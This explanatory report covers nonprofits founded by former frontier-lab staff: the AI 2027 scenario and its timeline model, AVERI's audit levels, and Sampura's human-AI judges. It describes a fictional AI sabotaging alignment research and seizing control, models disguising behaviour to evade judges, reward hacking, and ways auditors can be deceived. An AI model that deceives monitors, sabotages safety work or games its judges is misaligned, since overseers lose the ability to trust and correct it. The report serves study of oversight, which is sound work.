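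The number of departures is better established than the reasons for them. Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, and he said they had not coordinated. He admitted he could not speak for all of them. Schulman contradicted him directly, and went further than the politeness usual for a departing executive. According to Dupré's *OpenAI Cofounder Quits to Join Rival Started by Other Defectors*, Schulman wrote when he left in August that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research, and that he wanted to focus on it more and return to hands-on work.

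Besides these 15, the table includes two people from OpenAI's policy side, Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe. O'Keefe left to become director of research at the Institute for Law & AI.

| First known destination | People who left OpenAI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Rival lab | Leike and Schulman (both Anthropic) |
| Company or fund | Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence), Aschenbrenner (an investment fund) |
| Nonprofit joined | O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI) |
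| Nonprofit founded | Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Brundage (AVERI) |
| Not classified | Izmailov, Saunders, Lowe, Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda, Markov |

Two of the 17 (12%) founded a nonprofit. Among the seven with a classified destination, the share is 29%, but this is almost certainly too high. Founding an organisation is usually more public than taking a research job, so the ten unclassified people are less likely to include founders. Other policy staff probably also left, and including them would lower the share further unless they had also founded something.

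Leike criticised OpenAI as sharply as anyone, but moving to Anthropic let him keep doing alignment research with large models. Kokotajlo's forecasting didn't require a data centre, and he had good reason to want to publish without an employer's permission.

### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo was known as a forecaster before OpenAI hired him in 2022. In 2021 he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop, and promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the job limited what Kokotajlo could say in public, and the sequel did not appear. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

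The scenario predates the organisation. Eli Lifland, one of its main authors, told Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he wrote the first version in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". Kokotajlo didn't leave OpenAI until April, so the project probably began while he still worked there.

The AI Futures Project's first legal name was Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. Wikipedia dates its formation to October 2024, while another online reference page, *AI Futures Project*, gives "2024-2025". The nonprofit still called itself new on the website for *AI 2027*, which came out in April 2025. It most likely formed in 2024 and became publicly known in 2025.

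Kokotajlo's two research leads are Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute, and Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean works on chip production and Brendan Halstead on forecasting AI capabilities. Lauren Mangla and Nicole Sanna run the organisation day to day. An earlier AI Futures Project team page listed Jonas Vollmer as chief operating officer, but the current page does not list him.

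Kokotajlo's years at OpenAI gave him knowledge and a public profile, but nobody else on his team lists a job at a frontier lab. Most came from AI safety nonprofits, fellowships or forecasting groups. METR's founder, by contrast, joined a former OpenAI colleague's organisation.

The team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, with Larsen as lead author. It describes what the team thinks the US government should do about AI, whereas *AI 2027* tried to predict what would happen.

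### How the team built *AI 2027*

Lifland and his colleagues thought people often warned of an AI takeover without working out how one would unfold. They wanted a scenario detailed enough for others to say which step they found implausible. After Larsen joined in mid-2024, he, Lifland and Kokotajlo spent about nine more months on the content. Dean worked part-time on the forecasts for computing power and security. Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

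In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems have almost fully automated coding, and China steals the leading model. Each generation of AI then helps build a better one, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

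The story has two endings. If the committee votes to keep racing, the AI gains control of the economy and the military, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and ends up with an aligned AI, though only a few people may hold most of the power. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. They tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic.

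The scenario rests, to different degrees, on separate forecasts of computing power, security, the AI's goals, when coding would be fully automated, and how fast progress would be after that. Dean finished most of the computing forecast early, and the team copied its numbers into the text. For the AI's goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and chose the most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. The team also drew on wargames, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments.

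The date and speed forecasts came later and had less influence. Moving the crucial events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the team made few changes. Lifland says the forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, although the speed forecast helped space out the milestones. The story is therefore not the output of a mathematical model.

AI 2027 uses that year because it was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI when the authors started writing, meaning he thought AGI equally likely to come before or after it. By publication his median had moved to 2028, while Lifland's was around 2031. Both still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years.

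### The objection to the timeline model

The model behind the date starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It extrapolates the horizon and estimates how long it would need to be for an AI to automate coding completely. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth in the horizon, in which each doubling takes the same amount of progress as the one before. He gave 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less progress, and 10% to growth slower than exponential.

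A simplified example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that an AI has a two-hour horizon and that the first doubling takes six months. If every later doubling also takes six months, ten doublings take five years and produce a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year. If instead each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total time for *all* future doublings is

6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

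The horizon becomes infinite after the same five years. Changing the 10% to 15% brings that date forward to 40 months, and changing it to 5% pushes it back to ten years. (The real model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms and data, so its dates also depend on how fast those grow.)

This curve drew the strongest criticism. On 19 June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the team had not justified the superexponential curve and that other parts of the model were also flawed. Lifland had released an improved version eleven days earlier, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, agreed on the main point. Its author had already set the probability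 of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the team's code.

Lifland defends the curve by arguing that growth must at some point become faster than exponential if AI is eventually to beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Such an AI's success rate would never fall to one half, however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. He adds that moving from a 100-year task to a 500-year task should require fewer new skills than moving from one minute to five, because anyone who can plan and correct mistakes for a century already has most of the necessary skills.

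This is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend eventually, but it doesn't show when. Filan asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not, say, in 2053. Lifland acknowledged that the shape of the curve was very hard to set and called this one of the method's two biggest limitations. He had chosen the shape mainly from his own sense of how hard the different steps were, and partly to fit past data.

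He accepted several of titotal's specific points and changed the model, but rejected the broader claim that such modelling has little value. The team argued that publishing a flawed model at least lets other people see the assumptions and improve on them. The critique is good evidence for that argument. The drawback is that many readers will have seen the original graphs and not the corrections.

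The team still thinks growth is likely to be superexponential, and Lifland puts about 90% on this in its newer model. But the team later changed its mind about the method. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, it wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full coding automation.

### How the forecast has fared

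AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A simple average of the 15 numerical predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category, which gave the lower figure.

| Measure | *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |
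| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leader's advantage over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast the team uses. Progress was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph the team originally published. The team acknowledged that the graph contained an error.

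Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions held up. It predicted that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations, often fail in practice and be most useful for coding. Its authors admitted that some of its other correct statements had already been true when it was published.

In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The increase doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up, because the team had also dropped older predictions, including one about a coding-test score that it had missed badly. Several predictions for mid-2026 also failed. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security described in the story. The largest numerical miss was on a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI, which had not risen.

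The team grades its own work, and some of the quantities it grades are its own estimates, most clearly how much AI speeds up AI research. Progress on that measure looked slow largely because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Revenue and test scores are more reliable evidence because other people measure them.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to about 2030 in the year after publication. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

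The team now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. In August Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. But the present uplift is uncertain. METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, which it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date by about two years.

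Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three himself. He and his co-authors write that they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may still have leaned towards numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

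## What is AVERI, and what else have former OpenAI staff founded?

AVERI is a US think tank that wants outside auditors to examine the safety practices of every frontier AI company. Miles Brundage cofounded it in 2025, and it launched publicly in 2026. Two of the six nonprofits were founded in 2026, or three if AVERI is counted by its launch date.

### Why Brundage left OpenAI

Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024 and planned to leave two days later, after more than six years at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). By then he was advising its executives and board on AGI readiness, meaning how well the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Teams under him had started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, and had led the work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks.

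Brundage's *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* gives several reasons for leaving and doesn't rank them. He wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and his job left no time for some of the research he thought important. OpenAI's publications were scrutinised so heavily that he found it hard to write about every topic he cared about. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from anyone with a financial interest in the industry. He had already told OpenAI's leaders a fair amount of what he thought they needed to do.

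Unlike Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, Brundage did not resign in protest. He called his position "essentially my dream job" and wrote that most people who could work at OpenAI probably should. His complaint about the company's publishing rules was mild. He had helped write them and thought some limits were reasonable, but the restrictions had become too much for him.

He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. But he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its members elsewhere. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on frontier policy, resigned soon afterwards and mentioned his departure and the end of the team.

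Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit but had not yet settled on auditing. Of the six research interests he listed, the one on safety regulation is closest to AVERI's work. A company that can't check whether its rivals are cutting corners will tend to assume that they are, which gives it a reason to do the same. A trustworthy outside check would weaken that reason, but companies have secrets to protect, so Brundage wanted to find ways for them to prove they were safe without revealing them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he points to an earlier paper in which he and others had already proposed third-party audits.

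### What an audit would examine

AVERI published its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), on launch day. The paper's 48 authors include three METR employees and Cullen O'Keefe, another policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Under the proposal, auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The outside standards matter because a company can truthfully say that it follows its own safety policy even if the policy is weak.

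Audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing AI, for example to carry out cyberattacks
- AI systems behaving in ways that nobody intended
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harm that arises from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

This list was checked against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and covered all of them except incidents that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is reassuring about familiar problems, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers disasters that haven't happened yet.

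The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The company may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Safeguards on the public product don't help if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server. Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The attack on Hugging Face six months later supports this part of the proposal, because an audit limited to released products could easily have missed agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test.

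All this takes much more access than a customer has. At a minimum, auditors would query several versions of a model, including some without safety filters. In deeper audits, they would also examine the model's internal workings, training records, incident reports and meeting minutes, and interview staff. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors already do.

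### Four levels of assurance

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The costs below are rough estimates, which the paper describes as highly uncertain, and the dates are its projections from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, other systems | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
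| 2: moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, repeated company tests, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

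Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and they think governments may need it to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

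A hypothetical example shows the difference between levels 1 and 3. Suppose a lab claims that none of its models can reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack. A level 1 auditor tests the latest model for three weeks, with and without its filters, and finds no evidence of this ability. The auditor can report that result for this model, but a more skilled tester might have got the model to do more, and the lab may have a stronger model that it didn't show the auditor.

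A level 3 auditor can look for hidden models by checking how the lab used its computing power. A lab with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available in a 30-day month. Suppose its records account for 2.95 million of these, leaving a gap of 50,000. If the auditor and the lab have agreed that a major training run is one that uses more than 200,000 chip-days, the gap is too small to contain one. The auditor can then report that there was no undisclosed major run that month, which reveals far more about the lab as a whole than a test of one model. If the records accounted for only 2.7 million chip-days, the gap would be 300,000 and the auditor could not draw this conclusion.

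Even the better result depends on genuine records. A lab could still hide a training run by faking its records, and an auditor would need level 4's hardware checks and surprise inspections to rule that out.

Real inspections don't always fit the scale. Researchers from METR and Redwood went beyond ordinary testing when they investigated that attack, because they worked on OpenAI's premises. But their investigation lasted six days, and a level 2 audit takes months.

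### Who could make companies accept audits?

At the launch, Brundage told Fortune that nobody was forcing AI companies to work with outside experts, but he described several groups that might do so. Large businesses could demand an audit before buying a model. Insurers that cover business interruptions could require that the AI a client depends on has passed one. Investors could ask for audits because a lab that went public without them might face lawsuits if an accident hurt its share price.

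The argument about insurers is the most developed of these. Some insurers exclude harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk, and audits could give them the information they need to set a price. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, is among AVERI's donors. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mainly for everyday risks from using AI, not for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They add that customers can't put pressure on every lab either, giving the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which doesn't prioritise selling products.

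They therefore see a role for governments, starting with audit requirements for the AI that governments buy for health and defence. They want private auditors to do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. A public-interest body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They base this proposal on the board that has overseen US financial auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

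Illinois soon went beyond government purchasing with SB 315, the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* explains that audits start in 2028 and check only whether a developer follows its own published safety framework.

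That covers roughly the first of the two jobs AVERI would give auditors. A company that promises little could pass easily, and according to the earlier launch paper, companies' claims about their safeguards were often too vague to verify. In an episode of Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* recorded before Illinois acted, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in earlier laws in California and New York and argued for auditing whole organisations.

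AVERI's part in the Illinois law is less clear. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the bill. He expected labs to use the four largest accounting firms for audits, but thought they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR and AVERI. This would be an odd role for AVERI, because Brundage had said it was not interested in conducting audits itself.

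Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California's governor signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. One sets standards for the organisations that employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators. Neither appears to make audits compulsory. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful AI companies should have to host evaluators inside the company, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. It is unclear whether AVERI helped shape either law.

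Six companies also signed a White House document in September that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Brundage had hoped to have audits in place before a crisis, but the companies signed after AI agents had attacked business and government websites.

### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

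Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest labs. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, though it would also take staff time. The objection is stronger for small developers, and the launch paper concedes that some might drop a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit.

A shortage of auditors and standards is a more serious problem. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, asked the governor of Illinois to veto SB 315 because the necessary standards, certifying bodies and methods "simply do not exist". AVERI partly agrees. Its paper says there are no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for these audits, and estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations of frontier AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have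 until 2028 to prepare, and that checking a company against its own promises is a fairly modest task. This argument is convincing for the audit Illinois requires, but much less so for level 3 or 4 audits.

AVERI is trying to fill this gap. Its staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, which covers issues like conflicts of interest and evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one for full audits. AVERI now has a director of standards, Patricia Paskov. She and Brundage also mentor researchers through a training programme, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*.

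AVERI's most concrete work since its launch concerns secrecy. In August 2026 it published a report on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. If Google had seen the questions, it could have trained a later model to answer them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the test worked:

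1. Both sides approved the code for the test, and a hardware check let them confirm that this was the code running.
2. The encrypted questions and weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off area of Google's hardware.
3. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results.

Earlier enclave tests with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only small systems not in commercial use, so a test on a commercial model is progress. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and grading its answers is only a small part of an audit. An enclave also can't make it safe to show outsiders meeting minutes. For such material, the launch paper suggests that auditors work at the company's offices or on laptops the company monitors.

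The hardest objection to answer is that companies would pay their own auditors. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one refused to give its top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency would lose business at once, while any penalty for lax ratings was years away and too small to threaten it.

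Scholl was criticising a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit and AVERI donor. Under Fathom's plan, developers that pass a private check would get some protection from lawsuits. AVERI doesn't propose this trade, and it warns in its paper that a broad legal shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. But Scholl's point about competition applies to any auditor that a company chooses and pays.

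Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, limit how much an auditor depends on one client, and require waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors. They also suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits, but they don't choose between these options. They require someone other than the company to pay only from level 3 upwards, so the audits that are most practical now still allow a company to pay its own auditor.

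Even an honest auditor may not be able to predict what a model will do. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of AVERI's paper, told NPR that evaluations become less reliable as they expand from one model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents. This is a difficulty for AVERI's proposal that auditors look at everything. Auditors can use records and interviews to check whether a company followed its procedures, but not to establish that those procedures are enough.

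Audits also need someone with the power to act on them, for example by stopping the release of a model that an auditor reports is dangerous. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). AVERI agrees in its paper that audits don't replace regulation and need meaningful standards that companies have strong reasons to meet.

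### Other projects by former OpenAI staff

Former OpenAI employees also took part in the 2025 campaign against the company's restructuring. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter published that April, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a plan that would have taken control of the business away from OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, spoke for the former employees. The following month, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control, though it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed. The campaign is best treated as a coalition, since its supporters included academics and other outsiders, and it had one immediate aim and no staff or continuing programme like AVERI's.

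AVERI's paper lists Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as a co-author under the name Clear-Eyed AI. Clear-Eyed AI is his newsletter, so it doesn't count as a nonprofit either.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, is not known to have founded anything. It is too early to conclude much from this, because Brundage launched AVERI almost 15 months after leaving OpenAI.

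## What have people leaving DeepMind and Anthropic founded?

Sampura Research is the only nonprofit in the table whose founder came directly from DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving also worked at DeepMind, but he joined a government institute before founding Resolution. As of late November 2026, no former Anthropic employee appears to have founded an AI safety nonprofit, although one has chosen to join METR.

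### How Sampura began

Rishub Jain worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning protein-folding project, before he moved to its safety team. There he studied how people and AI systems could work together to check other AI systems. In 2024 he and several colleagues published a paper showing that people working with AI found more vulnerabilities than AI alone, but the advantage was fairly small. This discouraged some of the team, NDTV Profit reports. Jain thought they had only begun to explore the approach, his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team.

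He continued the research in his own time and paid for some of the computing himself. His profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, lists a $30,000 donation for work on using people and AI together to identify harm. He thought about becoming an independent researcher and mentoring younger ones, but then found that philanthropists would support something larger. He and Joshua Jacob founded Sampura with a grant from Coefficient Giving.

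The two announced that they had left Google DeepMind to start it, so Jacob probably worked there too. However, NDTV Profit describes him only as a former Google employee who planned to join.

Sampura therefore grew out of a disagreement about which research was worth doing. Jain also took part in a drive to unionise DeepMind's staff and joined colleagues in warning about military uses of AI. But Sampura doesn't campaign on either issue, and Jacob describes its task as overseeing future models however capable they become.

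### A judge made of people and AI

Sampura uses the word "judge" for any person, AI system or combination of the two that reads a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and decides whether the AI behaved correctly and as intended. Its founders plan to spend their first six months building better judges. They may try these out with third-party evaluators before taking them to frontier labs. They want the labs to use the judges in evaluations, in monitoring deployed models and in training, where a judge's verdicts help determine which behaviour the model learns.

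People can't read everything that thousands of AI agents do, so a hybrid judge has to limit how many records people review. One option is for the AI to review every record and pass the ones it is unsure about to a person.

Suppose an AI judge reviews 10,000 records, 100 of which contain harmful behaviour, and misses 20 of those 100. Human reviewers have time to read 500 records. If the AI had low confidence in its verdicts on 12 of the 20 it missed, and the reviewers recognise 9 of these, the number missed falls from 20 to 11, with people reading only 5% of the records.

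The result is much worse if the AI judge is confidently wrong. A model that has learned to disguise its behaviour might leave the judge unsure about only 2 of the 20. The reviewers would then miss at least 18. Choosing the 500 records at random wouldn't help much, because they would include only about one of the 20. A hybrid judge of this kind therefore depends on how well the AI can tell when its judgement is unreliable.

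Jain and Jacob plan a public leaderboard that compares their judge with human reviewers and with AI-only judges built on models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They hope it will show where human input is most valuable. They also want to build a tool that lets ordinary users report when an agent is going off course.

### The case for leaving people out

AI reviewers are faster and cheaper than people, so researchers can test new ideas sooner. Some studies suggest that AI reviewers are already better than people at spotting vulnerabilities in models, and their lead may grow. If so, people who overrule an AI judge will increasingly be wrong. Jain's own 2024 result gives this view some support, since adding people brought only a modest gain.

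Jain replies that a model is less likely to learn to exploit gaps in its oversight if people take part from the beginning. Training rewards a model for whatever the judge approves, so if the judge has a blind spot, the model can learn to exploit it. A second AI judge may have the same blind spot, especially if its developers built it similarly, whereas a person's mistakes are more likely to differ.

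This argument doesn't require people to be better judges than AI. Suppose an AI judge misses 20% of harmful acts and a person misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated and both review every case, they will both miss only 8%. If the person misses everything the AI misses, adding the person leaves the figure at 20%. The leaderboard could help show which of these is closer to the truth.

The founders expect that for many years people will have useful strengths that AI lacks. They accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but object to assuming so from the start. This is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but a much weaker one for expecting labs to pay for human reviewers if the gain from using them stays small.

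Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts the value of general safety benchmarks. She points out that doctors don't call a drug safe in general, because regulators test it for a particular illness, dose and type of patient. She wants evaluations that fit the ways people use AI. Sampura has named fairly specific problems, including unsafe conversations with children and dependence on AI companions, so its tests could partly meet her objection. But a single score averaged over all of these problems would hide a judge's poor performance on any one of them.

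The leaderboard scores each judge against a set of right answers, but someone has to supply them, and reasonable people disagree about when a conversation shows cultural bias or unhealthy dependence. Even a perfect judge can only apply the standard it is given, so if that standard is incomplete, a model can satisfy the judge without doing what people wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Sampura's founders acknowledge the problem and plan to work on the standards later.

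Better judges could also help labs make their models more capable, because the same methods can check whether a model has solved a hard technical problem. The founders want their work to help safety more than it helps capabilities. Whether it does will depend largely on what labs use the judges for.

### Palisade and the Collective Intelligence Project

Two older nonprofits could change the count for these labs. One is Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking and control. The table leaves it out because its director, Jeffrey Ladish, worked for Anthropic only as an outside consultant, not as an employee. If contractors counted, Anthropic would have one nonprofit in the table.

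The Collective Intelligence Project looks for ways to give the public a say in how new technologies, including AI, are governed. One of its founders, Saffron Huang, reportedly worked at DeepMind previously. Without firm evidence that she was a regular employee there, this report leaves the Project out of the table. It might not qualify even with such evidence. Public participation can make AI safer but is also an end in itself, so reducing harm from advanced AI is not clearly the Project's main purpose.

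### The resignations of 2026

Alex Turner, a safety research scientist at DeepMind, left in June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner writes that his campaign inside Google began when he objected to the company selling cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January. He then tried to stop Google from agreeing to a military deal without firm limits on how the Pentagon could use its AI.

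Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight methods, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. According to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he says senior policy staff received it but did nothing with it before Google signed the contract. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to his ideas. The contract describes the AI as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but this description is a weak safeguard on its own because Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions about how the AI is used.

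He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed in July. JawaPos' *AI Google untuk Pentagon Picu Gejolak Internal* (2026) reported that he was doing independent work on AI safety while deciding what to do next. He doesn't appear to have founded anything since.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

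If any of these people founded a nonprofit about military AI, it might not fit the table easily. An organisation that tried to keep people in control of AI weapons would probably qualify as an AI safety nonprofit, but one that opposed Google's work for immigration enforcement probably wouldn't, for the same reason that DAIR doesn't. The definition may therefore exclude some of what former DeepMind employees go on to do.

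At Anthropic, Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Its headline wrongly puts him at Anthropic for three years. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. If Coxon founded a nonprofit, it would count for both labs, though OpenAI probably had more influence on him.

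Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he switched from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He now thinks only political action can slow the companies down. Two reports of his November interview with the news agency AFP differ on what he might do at a nonprofit. The English report mentions AI safety research, while the French one, in Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), mentions *prospective*, the study of possible futures. The French version fits better with his remark in the same interview that there isn't enough time left for safety research.

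Coxon might also return to a lab. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he said at Stanford he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research.

Other departing employees joined rival labs. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, announced in June that he was leaving DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced his move to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). An Anthropic safety researcher left earlier in the year to take up poetry, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

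| Person | Lab | Left or announced departure in 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Silver | DeepMind | January | Founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence |
| Rishub Jain | DeepMind | May | Founded a nonprofit, Sampura |
| Noam Shazeer | DeepMind | June | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | DeepMind | June | Anthropic |
| Alex Turner | DeepMind | June | Independent safety work |
| Sofia Liguori | DeepMind | October | Not known |
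| A safety researcher | Anthropic | Before September | Poetry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | August | Joined a nonprofit, METR |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September | Plans to work for a nonprofit |

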